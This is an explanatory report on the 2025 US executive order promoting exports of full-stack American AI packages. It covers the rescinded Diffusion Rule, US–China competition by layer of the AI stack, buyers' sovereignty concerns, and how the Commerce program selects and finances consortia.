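# The 2025 US executive order on exporting the American AI technology stack

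## What the order says and what came before it

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", on 23 July 2025. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program and invite consortia of companies to propose packages of chips, cloud services, AI models and applications for foreign buyers. US officials promote the packages that Commerce selects, and federal lenders may help finance them.

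The order came out alongside America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy for AI. Ten weeks earlier, the administration had abandoned the Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation on how American AI could spread abroad.

### The AI stack and export licences

An AI stack is the set of layers needed to run AI. The official text of the order, the Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), lists five:

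- hardware and cloud: AI chips, servers, data-centre storage, networking and cloud services
- data pipelines, which collect and prepare data, and systems for labelling it
- AI models and systems
- measures to keep those models and systems secure
- applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or agriculture

A full-stack package is one offer that covers all five.

AI chips carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia's H100 is a common reference point for comparing them. To train a model, developers link thousands of these chips into a cluster, feed the model data and adjust its numerical parameters, or weights, until its outputs become useful. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open-weight models), while others keep them secret (closed models). Cloud companies rent out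 computing power over the internet, so a customer in one country can use chips in another.

An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled item to a given destination or user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues these licences for AI chips. Its rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to send the most advanced chips to China. A year later it extended the requirement to more countries, including Gulf and Central Asian states, partly because it feared buyers there would pass chips on to China. Most of the world could still buy without a licence.

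### The Diffusion Rule

In the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule, published on 15 January 2025, imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips for every destination, then relaxed it country by country. Exporters had until 15 May to comply. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, describes the result as three tiers.

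Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies there could generally buy the most advanced chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on to barred users. Tier 3 consisted of Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, and the existing near-ban on sales to them stayed in place. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and Brazil, were in Tier 2. Eligibility depended on where a company or its parent was headquartered as well as where the company was located, so the German subsidiary of a Chinese firm could not use Germany's exemption.

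Tier 2 was the new part. BIS capped the total computing power that exporters could send to each Tier 2 country under ordinary licences, measured in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The cap for each country was 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to the end of 2027.

The cap of 790 million TPP equals about 50,000 H100s. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) equates another limit in the rule, 26.9 million TPP, with about 1,700 H100s, or roughly 15,800 TPP per chip. Dividing 790 million by 15,800 gives 50,000. A country that bought faster chips would have reached the cap with fewer of them.

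The same conversion works for the other Tier 2 limits:

| Route into a Tier 2 country | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year, no licence needed | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, with a government agreement | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, per company per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
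| The same, in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

BIS would presume in favour of granting licences until a country reached its cap, then refuse further applications. A government could raise its cap, to at most double, by giving the US government assurances about protecting the chips. The small-order exemption was meant for work far short of training a leading model. It covered only direct sales, and the exporter had to notify BIS.

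Data-centre operators could get much more by becoming validated end users, which required a security review and continuing obligations. An operator from any country outside Tier 3 could apply for national status, which carried its own allowance in each country where it operated. BIS set those allowances about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Operators headquartered in Tier 1 could instead seek universal status and build almost anywhere outside Tier 3 under a single authorisation. They could place no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American operators also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

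The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips that went to approved operators did not count toward the host country's cap. The 50,000 cap therefore applied only to sales to unapproved buyers, and a Tier 2 country with several approved operators could have ended up with many times that number.

The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations required a licence, and BIS would presume against granting one outside Tier 1. But companies headquartered in Tier 1 could store such weights anywhere outside Tier 3 if they met security standards. Open-weight models were exempt, and so was any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, since nobody would have reason to steal it. Foreign customers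 could still use even the most advanced American models over the internet. BIS set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have been useless.

### Why BIS wrote it, and who objected

BIS's case for the rule began with the dangers of advanced models, which officials expected to help with cyberattacks, military planning and the making of chemical or biological weapons. Any export of the models, or of the chips to train them, raised the risk of theft or diversion, and public reports had already identified Chinese companies that bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in third countries. BIS worried most about model weights, because a thief can copy them endlessly. The rule also had a commercial rationale. BIS accepted that foreign users could not get the full benefit of AI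 without large numbers of chips, and that American developers might need big clusters abroad to stay ahead. It therefore sought to keep the largest training clusters in the United States and allied countries and let most other trade continue.

The Carnegie Endowment describes this as a compromise between controlling the technology, promoting American products and gaining leverage over other governments. The caps provided the leverage, because a Tier 2 government could get more chips by adopting American security standards.

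India and Israel complained about their exclusion from the favoured group. The tiers also divided the European Union, with France and Germany in the favoured group and Poland and Portugal outside it. American companies wanted foreign markets to stay open, and the software and cloud company Oracle argued for a policy to "flood the zone" with American products.

The caps would have hurt some countries much more than others. Carnegie judged that 50,000 H100s would cover much of the commercial demand in most Tier 2 countries, since most data centres hold far fewer, but that India would hit its limit quickly. It also thought the 7 per cent limit on universal operators did little for security. It found the exemption for small orders too loose, because a buyer could set up several shell organisations and claim it for each, and suggested a starting limit of around 300 H100s. It also noted that the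 rule gave Tier 2 countries no stated way to move up to Tier 1. In its analysis, published a week before the compliance date, Carnegie advised keeping a system of tiers and repairing it.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement. BIS issued the formal notice eighteen months later, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), where it confirmed that it had never enforced the rule.

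### From the Action Plan to the order

After the withdrawal, the older controls on China, the Gulf and Central Asia remained in force, but there was no general policy on how American AI should reach other countries. In the same month the administration struck deals to send chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where exports required licences under the 2023 controls. *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), interprets the July order as an attempt to turn those deals into a general programme.

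The argument for the order came from the Action Plan. The government's page for the plan, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes a race for "global dominance" in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. On exports, the plan, as quoted by IAPS, recommends setting up a programme within Commerce to gather proposals from industry consortia for full-stack packages. Commerce should then choose among the proposals and work with the State Department, the government's export and development lenders and its trade-promotion bodies to bring about deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". Neither the plan nor the order specified those requirements.

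Trump signed the order the same day. Its purpose section says the United States must lead in developing AI and ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", to strengthen alliances and secure American technological dominance. The policy section adds the aim to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". The rest of the order sets out how Commerce is to choose packages and which federal financing tools can support them.

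The order does not mention the Diffusion Rule or China, although China is plainly the main adversary in view. It lists no target countries, because applicants choose their own. Only Congress can appropriate money, so the order provides none, and agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations". It also leaves the licensing rules unchanged, and mentions export controls only to require that every proposal comply with them.

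The order replaced the Diffusion Rule as a strategy for spreading American AI, but not as law. The Diffusion Rule was a binding regulation on how much computing power exporters could send where. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and this one concerns which offers they should help to sell. Trump could also have directed the agency responsible for the Diffusion Rule to rewrite it, but he did not do so in this order. The rule stayed on the books, unenforced, until November 2026.

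A buyer in Saudi Arabia needed a licence for advanced chips before the order and still needed one afterwards, even if the chips came in a package that Commerce had selected. A buyer in India had generally not needed a licence since BIS shelved the Diffusion Rule, and could order the same chips outside the Exports Program. At the outset, IAPS called the programme an alternative to the Biden framework "focused entirely on export promotion", and found it hard to say what the programme would change where companies could already export freely.

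### From "AI" to "SI"

Official documents from late 2026 use a different term for AI. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The instruction applies only to new material, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), so existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term.

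The technology covered is the same. *AI by any other name?*, by the lawyer Jennifer Dickey, points out that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. In ordinary technical use, "superintelligence" refers more narrowly to a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, and an "SI chip" in a Commerce rule has nothing to do with that. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

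Commerce switched from "AI" to "SI", and by November 2026 the American AI Exports Program had become the American SI Exports Program. In early December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI".

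## The strategic case against China and how foreign buyers see it

The order aims to reduce the world's dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Its supporters want the United States to act soon, because they expect countries to keep the AI stack they adopt first. Switching is hard once developers have learned one set of tools and written software that depends on it, so customers stay as the market grows. Market share brings revenue, influence over technical standards and leverage over governments that rely on the products.

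*Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, gives two examples. One is CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software for programming its chips. So many researchers and companies build on CUDA that they have good reason to keep buying Nvidia's chips. The other is mobile phone standards. Around 2000, the European standard GSM competed with the American CDMA. The institute considers CDMA the better technology, but more companies committed to GSM, which had over 90 per cent of the market by 2014.

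The case is urgent because China is short of chips. *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), the Center for a New American Security's advice to the Commerce Department, describes a "narrow window" when countries are choosing their technology and Chinese firms have few chips to spare.

### The 5G precedent

Supporters often cite 5G mobile networks as a warning. According to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a comparison of Chinese and Western technology by the research firm Rhodium Group, Beijing reportedly told Chinese phone companies to buy at least 70 per cent of their 4G equipment, and later more than 90 per cent of their 5G equipment, from the two national manufacturers, Huawei and ZTE. That protected home market helped the two firms grow large enough to compete abroad, which they did with generous state export finance. Since 2018 they have made about half of all sales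 of 5G radio equipment outside China and the G7.

Washington's Clean Network campaign to keep Chinese suppliers out of foreign networks had mixed results, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), an analysis from the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin. Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* criticizes the program's design but calls its strategic logic sound. It warns that the problem could recur with AI, and expects China to pair the few chips it can export with other infrastructure and state backing.

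The comparison with 5G works best for equipment. A phone company that leaves Huawei has to buy and install new base stations, and a data-centre owner who leaves Nvidia faces a similar bill. Rhodium Group points out that changing AI model provider is far easier than replacing hardware, and that many companies already use several models side by side. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that sent Commerce advice in December 2025, expects cloud services to hold customers best, because subscribers keep paying for computing, software and applications, while a one-off sale of chips creates a weaker tie.

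Figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, suggest that loyalty to a model can be weak. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026, with about 61 per cent of usage among the top models. American models lost those customers despite an early lead, and Chinese models might lose them too. But OpenRouter attracts developers who want to switch between models, and its figures leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

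Market share brings revenue in chips and cloud services. The America First Policy Institute says American semiconductor companies make about three-quarters of their sales abroad, and CNAS says Google and Microsoft earn roughly half their revenue there. Open-weight models bring in much less, since anyone can download them.

Influence over standards is only loosely tied to market share. Rhodium Group reports that India and several EU countries plan to follow China in reserving for mobile networks a band of radio spectrum that the United States has given to Wi-Fi. India plans to do this even though it is moving away from Chinese equipment suppliers. A country that uses its leverage over foreign customers can also drive them away. Graylin and Rosenwasser think Washington's brief cut-off of Anthropic's best models in June 2026 did lasting damage to foreign trust.

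### American and Chinese strengths by layer

Rhodium Group uses a wider definition of the stack than the order does. It compares China with a group it calls the G7+, made up of the G7, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

| Layer | Stronger side | One of Rhodium Group's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | China, by far | China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials |
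| Energy | China | It could power more than twice the data-centre capacity projected for the US in 2030 |
| Chips | G7+, by far | Taiwan's TSMC has over 11 times the advanced manufacturing capacity of Huawei and its partner SMIC |
| Cloud | G7+, by far | US firms outspent Chinese ones 10 to 1 on data centres in 2025 |
| AI models | Even | Chinese models trail by 3 to 14 months but lead in downloads |
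| Networks | G7+, slightly | China matches the G7+ in sales of mobile radio equipment |
| Devices | China, by far | China made 47 per cent of smartphone exports in 2023 |

The order's five layers leave out raw materials, energy supply, mobile networks, and devices. China leads in three of those four. The American advantage that the Exports Program tries to use is mainly in chips and cloud services.

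IFP cites estimates from BIS and the research firm SemiAnalysis that China made between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025. It estimates that American vendors made about 11 million, a projection that assumes 50 per cent annual growth from 4.8 million in 2023. On these numbers, American vendors made roughly 14 to 55 times as many chips as China. The gap in computing power is probably wider, because Chinese chips are weaker. Rhodium Group calculates that Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's GB200 system to do the same work.

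Rhodium Group projected in 2026 that China could make the processors for 1.2 million to more than 6 million Huawei AI chips in 2027, depending on how many of the processors work and how much of its advanced capacity China devotes to them. Finished chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which China can no longer legally buy from abroad and has yet to mass-produce. Even 6 million would only equal the number of Blackwell chips Nvidia shipped in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Bresnick and colleagues wrote in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (November 2026) that China still could not meet its own companies' demand, let alone supply other countries. CNAS warned that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China would ease this shortage and free more Chinese chips for export.

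The United States leads in model capability, while China leads in the spread of open-weight models. Rhodium Group counts more than 2 billion downloads of Chinese models in 2025 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. They made up 41 per cent of the total, against 31 per cent for American models. Such counts exclude closed models such as Claude, so they are a poor measure of the whole market, but they do show where developers go for a model that they can modify and run themselves. Singapore's national model, the Emirati model K2-Think and a model from Rio de Janeiro's city government all build on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Rhodium Group also reports that companies can cut their bills by up to 90 per cent by sending routine work to cheap Chinese models and keeping expensive American ones for difficult tasks.

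China may not keep giving its best models away. Rhodium Group notes that developers need income to pay for computing power, that some have already tightened licences for large commercial users, and that Beijing may grow wary of releasing dangerous capabilities. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) also expects the most powerful Chinese models to stop being freely downloadable.

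### Chinese boxes and mixed stacks

Chinese companies already sell AI products in bundles. CNAS describes "AI in a box" packages from Huawei and Alibaba, marketed as combining Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud services and ready-trained models for customers with little technical expertise. The machine sits on the customer's premises, so sensitive data can stay there. IFP thinks the format could suit small markets that have no use for a large data centre, and wants the Exports Program to support American versions.

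Few of these boxes seem to have left China. IFP found that one box, from Huawei and the software company iFlytek, was advertised for sale in nearly 70 countries, but it could not tell whether anyone abroad had bought one. Each box holds 16 chips, so one sale in each of 70 countries would come to only 1,120 chips. Some Chinese customers have complained that the boxes are hard to expand and tie them to one supplier. Some boxes also contain American hardware. IFP concluded that an Alibaba box runs on Nvidia's H20 chips, based on the memory listed in its specifications.

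The case for an American bundle starts from the shortage of Chinese chips. A country that wants a large data centre soon has little choice but to buy American hardware. If the seller delivers that hardware as a running service, with an American cloud platform, models and applications, many customers will use what comes with it. A Chinese rival would then have to offer something better at several layers at once. IFP warns that if the seller delivers only the hardware, Chinese companies can put their own software on top.

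Even a complete bundle cannot stop a customer from using a Chinese model elsewhere, and American companies make this easy. Bresnick and colleagues found at least 16 providers outside China offering DeepSeek's latest model, including Amazon's cloud service. Nvidia publishes resources to help customers run Chinese models on its chips. The Exports Program forbids consortia to include Chinese open-weight models in their packages, but buyers can choose single layers of the stack, so a buyer could take only the chips and run a Chinese model such as Qwen on them. American chip exports may therefore help Chinese models spread, since China could not supply enough chips to run them worldwide.

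### Where to compete

IFP wants the programme's limited money to go to countries where China has a real chance of winning. It looked for three things:

- economic weight: a projected GDP above $150 billion in 2030 and a population above 50 million
- Chinese technological influence: a score of at least 50 per cent on the technology section of the China Index, which measures Chinese influence country by country
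- non-alignment: a swing state that hedges between Washington and Beijing, which rules out US adversaries, the G7 and the Five Eyes intelligence partners

IFP narrowed the eleven countries that passed to nine by dropping Mexico, where the United States already has strong leverage, and Pakistan, whose ties to China may be too close. It singles out Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia as emerging regional hubs, and suggests Thailand and the Philippines for smaller, quicker deals. It leaves out India because American companies already invest heavily there and China is not a major competitor.

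These are difficult markets. Smugglers have sent chips to China through South-East Asia, and Indonesia relies on Chinese investment for its telecoms. Demand may also fall short. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya in May 2024, but construction had reportedly not started by September 2025, partly for lack of customers. IFP accepts the risks because it thinks retreating to safer countries such as Uruguay would leave large economies to China.

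Others would give close allies more weight. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) recommends targeting treaty allies alongside swing states. Rhodium Group argues that the United States cannot match China's scale alone. The American chip industry depends on Taiwanese factories, South Korean memory and European and Japanese machinery, and only the allies' combined demand could support alternatives to Chinese minerals and devices. These are good reasons to cooperate with allies on supply, but weaker reasons to subsidise sales to them, since American companies already dominate many of their markets.

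The State Department pursues that cooperation separately, through a set of agreements called Pax Silica. The America First Policy Institute links its launch to October 2025, when China threatened to control products anywhere in the world that contained its rare earths. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) records seven founding members in December 2025 and 25 signatories by August 2026. Members cooperate on minerals, energy, chips and manufacturing. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Israel and India, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which sets up working groups to protect critical technology. It also promotes what Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) calls "Collaborative Sovereignty", in which members rely on one another to reduce their dependence on outsiders. In *San Francisco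 Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), China's Science and Technology Daily called the group an "exclusive small circle".

Pax Silica has also met popular resistance in the Philippines, one of the countries IFP recommends. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports mass demonstrations there against a planned technology hub.

### The buyers' objection

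A package that makes it hard to switch to Chinese technology also makes it hard to leave American technology. Many governments now want sovereign AI, meaning control over the AI systems, data and infrastructure they depend on. IFP says these governments want American technology without depending on the United States.

France put its Health Data Hub, a national store of medical data, on Microsoft's Azure cloud. After years of controversy over whether the US government could access the data, France moved the hub to a domestic provider, which shows that a determined government can leave an American provider despite the cost of switching. Just Security's contributors expect worse trouble for packages with official US backing, because they give advocates of sovereign AI an obvious target.

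GPPi offers European governments two ways to read the Exports Program. The first is that the administration has no coherent plan, and that officials wanted to respond to popular Chinese models, disagreed about how, and left the strategy to industry. The second is that the programme is an aggressive tool of trade policy. Washington could make access to restricted chips or models depend on buying the rest of the stack, or offer concessions on other issues to countries that choose American technology. GPPi thinks the truth is a mix, with the second reading closer to the original purpose and the first closer to what has happened. The fear of pressure has some basis, because Rhodium Group reports that Washington has already tied trade deals to promises to follow US export controls, which in effect cover Huawei's chips.

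American officials have tried to reassure buyers. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told an APEC meeting of Asia-Pacific governments in August 2025 that the United States wanted them to have "the AI sovereignty, data privacy, and technical customization" they demanded. IFP proposes delivering this by building data centres in the buyer's country and by using confidential computing. Local data centres would help to satisfy laws on where data must stay and give local regulators more authority. Only 33 countries had any public cloud computing for AI in mid-2025. Confidential computing protects data inside the chip while the chip processes it, so that even the company running the data centre should be unable to read it.

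How much this helps depends on what a government means by sovereignty. IFP notes that some governments want legal authority over the data centre, others care about the nationality of the cloud company, and a few care about who makes the chips. A local data centre meets the demand for legal authority, but it would not have settled the French dispute if an American company still ran it. Confidential computing comes closer to settling it because the operator would have little readable data to hand over, although the customer still has to trust the American chip.

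Neither measure prevents a cut-off. IFP recommends that American companies keep operating the infrastructure and lists the power to revoke access among the security benefits, but that power is a problem for a buyer worried about American pressure. A government could protect itself better by owning the hardware and running an open-weight model, which no supplier can withdraw once the customer has a copy. IFP recognises that some governments would prefer to own the hardware, but advises the US government to use its financing to steer them towards American-run cloud services.

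## How packages are proposed, chosen and supported

Companies that want official backing for a package have to form a consortium and apply to the Commerce Department. Under Section 3 of the order, they must at least cover all five layers, name target countries or regions, outline who will build, own and operate any data centres, and list the federal support they want. Under Section 4, the agencies that control federal financing must help the packages that Commerce selects.

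The order left the detailed rules to Commerce. Its export-promotion arm, the International Trade Administration, first put 28 questions to the public in *American AI Exports Program* (2025), a request for information from late October 2025, including whether foreign companies should take part, whether each consortium needed a leader, and whether to select many packages or few. Commerce gave its answers in the agency's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), which opened on 1 April 2026.

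### Who can take part

A pre-set consortium is a standing group that offers a full-stack package but has no particular buyer yet. It can have any number of members and any legal structure, and one member can supply several layers. The largest supplier by value in each layer must be a member, so a group cannot exclude its main chip supplier.

The anchor member leads the consortium and submits the proposal. It must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States, experience selling abroad and the capacity to deliver in several countries. An American subsidiary of a foreign group does not qualify.

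The other tests vary by layer:

| Layer | Main test |
|---|---|
| Hardware and cloud | Commerce presumes enough American content at 51 per cent of the layer's value |
| Data, security and applications | No supplier in the consortium may have its headquarters or majority owner in a country of concern |
| Models | US persons or companies must own and control at least 51 per cent of the model's owner, with an alternative for open-weight models |

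US law bars companies from countries of concern, above all China, from taking part in the programme as members, subcontractors or local partners. A minority Chinese shareholder does not automatically exclude a data or software company. The stricter wording for model owners omits the word "majority", so a minority stake might be enough to rule out a model.

Applicants must also disclose any hardware or cloud services from companies in countries of concern. Commerce probably accepts some Chinese components when their maker has no role in the consortium, since disclosure would serve little purpose if it rejected all such products.

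For an open-weight model, an American company can meet the ownership test by deploying, securing and supporting the model instead of owning it. A French open-weight model could therefore qualify, but one developed by a Chinese company could not. The call does not address models that an American company has built on a Chinese one. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) advises applicants to examine their own use of Chinese technology and their partners' ties to Chinese companies. The law firm thinks the rules could affect collaboration in the industry over the long term, even among companies that never join a designated consortium.

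### The 51 per cent presumption

US content means value from manufacturing in the United States, including American inputs, assembly and related services. A chip that an American company designed but had made in Taiwan may therefore add US content worth much less than its price.

Suppose a package has $200 million of hardware and cloud services and $100 million of software. If US content makes up $110 million of the hardware layer, or 55 per cent, the package meets the presumption. The calculation excludes the software, even if all of it is American.

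In the second package, US content makes up only $80 million of the hardware layer, or 40 per cent. Commerce may ask the consortium to adjust the package, or may designate it as it stands, perhaps because the sale would keep a Chinese supplier out of an important market. The first package is not guaranteed designation either, and could still be rejected for weak cybersecurity.

The call is not quite consistent on whether the hardware test is mandatory. One passage treats it as a requirement with case-by-case exceptions for foreign firms, but another says more broadly that a proposal that does not meet the presumption is not automatically disqualified.

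### Foreign firms and "national champions"

Foreign companies can join a consortium, but they need special permission to supply the largest share of the hardware layer or to provide the models without meeting the usual ownership test. Commerce calls a foreign firm with this permission a National Champion Enterprise. It grants the status only in exceptional cases, and only for a package for the firm's home country. For example, a Japanese company could have the status in a package for Japan but not in one for Indonesia.

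ITIF's *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025) urged Commerce to include allies because many governments were asking whether their own chips, models or applications could be part of an American package. A supporter of the programme argues in the Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* that allied governments need not choose between their own companies and the American offer, because a German cybersecurity firm or a British cloud provider can take part. This is true of supporting roles, but cloud services belong to the hardware layer, and a British provider that supplied most of that layer would need the special status, which it could use only in Britain.

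Press reports in November 2026 used a similar phrase for American companies. Stan (2026) wrote in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly about to become "AI national champions". EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, connects such a list to the Exports Program. Commerce's rules reserve National Champion Enterprise status for foreign firms, so none of these companies could hold it.

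### The national interest decision

The Commerce Department first checks that a proposal is complete. It then consults the State, War (formerly Defense) and Energy departments and the White House science office. The Secretary of Commerce decides whether designating the package would be in the national interest. Designated packages go on a list, or "menu", that US officials promote abroad.

Officials consider four factors: compliance with the programme's rules, the potential to advance the order's goals, national security, and cybersecurity. They don't use a scoring formula or rank proposals against one another, and the weight of each factor can vary with the proposal and the market. The call sets no limit on the number of packages, and the department promises to designate every proposal it finds to be in the national interest.

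Rejected applicants can revise and resubmit their proposals. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *FAQs* give some reasons for rejection, such as a consortium's failure to confirm who owns its members, or a criminal investigation of someone associated with a member for export-control violations.

### What designation brings

A designated package receives one or more kinds of help, when officials consider it in the US interest:

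- introductions to foreign officials and advocacy for particular deals
- a place at official events
- priority review of related export licence applications
- priority referrals to federal lenders

None of this guarantees a licence, a loan or a customer. The U.S. Department of Commerce can also support a rival consortium or a company outside the programme. Its page for applicants, *AI Consortia*, advertises "priority access to federal financing", but the call offers priority only in referrals, and each lender still applies its own legal limits and credit standards.

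The consortium needs a foreign buyer, who can choose the whole package or only some layers. The companies negotiate the contract, obtain any export licence they need and arrange the financing.

The Economic Diplomacy Action Group coordinates the federal financing. The Secretary of State chairs this group of agencies, which dates from June 2024. The order asks the secretary to develop a single government strategy for AI exports and to look for foreign regulations that hold back American products. It identifies the financial tools by the laws that authorise them, and those laws belong to three agencies:

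- The Export-Import Bank makes loans and guarantees loans from private banks. A guarantee can lower a foreign buyer's interest rate, because the US government covers the lender if the buyer defaults.
- The International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) invests in projects, lends alongside private investors and sells political risk insurance, which covers losses from expropriation, currency problems or conflict.
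- The Trade and Development Agency pays for technical assistance and feasibility studies, which help a buyer work out what it needs before it commits to a project.

IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* estimates that the Export-Import Bank and DFC have about $305 billion of combined lending authority over six years, or about $51 billion a year. That has to cover transport, energy and everything else the two agencies support. The Export-Import Bank accounts for about $100 billion of the total, and its leaders have signalled that they might put its entire share into energy and critical minerals.

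IFP puts the largest American cloud companies' expected AI investment at $650 billion for 2026, almost thirteen times the annual average of the federal lending authority. Federal loans are therefore unlikely to change what these companies do overall, though they could determine the outcome of a particular deal.

IFP argues that modest support can still attract private money. It cites a 2023 analysis in which political risk insurance brought in $2 billion that private investors would not otherwise have provided. It also cites the Trade and Development Agency's figure of $231 in American exports for every dollar the agency spent in the 2024 financial year. That ratio is so high that some of the exports would probably have happened without the agency's help.

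### From 78 applications to 33 packages

| Date | Step | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2025 | Commerce announces the programme's launch | 90 |
| 1 April 2026 | The call opens | 252 |
| 30 June 2026 | The call closes | 342 |
| 6 July 2026 | Commerce reports 78 applications | 348 |
| 16 November 2026 | Commerce names the first 33 packages | 481 |
| 30 November 2026 | On-demand applications open | 495 |

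Commerce announced the launch on the last day of the order's 90-day window, then took more than five months to open the call. The delay came partly from the consultation, which Commerce extended in November 2025 after requests from industry.

Commerce also appears to have missed its own target for decisions, which allowed 14 business days to check that a proposal was complete and then 60 calendar days to decide. For a complete proposal that arrived on 30 June, that time ran out around 19 September, eight weeks before the November announcement. Commerce may have met the target for some applicants, because the 60 days began only when officials had all the information they needed.

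In *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), the International Trade Administration thanked "numerous companies" for the 78 applications. It is hard to judge whether 78 was many or few, because Commerce had set no target and the number does not show how many companies took part. A company could join or lead several consortia. The first 33 designations amount to about 42 per cent of the applications.

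Commerce's published list names 19 anchor companies for the 33 consortia, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). Salesforce leads another consortium. Stan describes its package as combining Salesforce's cloud platform on American infrastructure, data management from Informatica, models from Salesforce and other companies, and software for building AI agents. Salesforce told reporters that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

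### Criticisms of the design

Just Security objects that Commerce named no priority countries, never defined the national interest and explained its four factors in fewer than 70 words. *An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, warns of "political gravity", a pull towards deals that officials and well-connected companies favour, whatever their strategic value.

Commerce's call states a general preference for markets with proven demand where American help could affect a choice between American technology and technology from a country of concern. Flexible criteria make sense because packages and markets differ so much. Commerce set no limit on designations, so it can designate one company's package without rejecting another's. The greater risk of favouritism comes later, when officials decide which of the 33 packages to recommend to a foreign minister or a federal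 lender. Commerce has not published a method for making those choices.

Another complaint is that consortia are burdensome to form. Before the call, IFP asked Commerce to let American companies apply alone, since many large ones could supply every layer and partners would have to agree on how to share costs, risks and legal liability. Commerce kept the consortium but set no minimum number of members, which dealt with much of this problem. But Just Security notes that a smaller company with one specialised product still has to find partners for the other four layers, even if a foreign buyer wants only that product.

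Critics also doubt whether the programme's support leads to deals that would not have happened otherwise. The first project that officials marketed as part of the programme was an AI data centre in South Korea. Just Security sees this as a sign that the programme may take credit for deals that companies would have made anyway, since South Korea is a close ally where American technology companies already do business. The project predates the 33 designations, so it is only an early indication. But the requirement that anchor members have experience abroad also favours companies that need less help, such as Salesforce.

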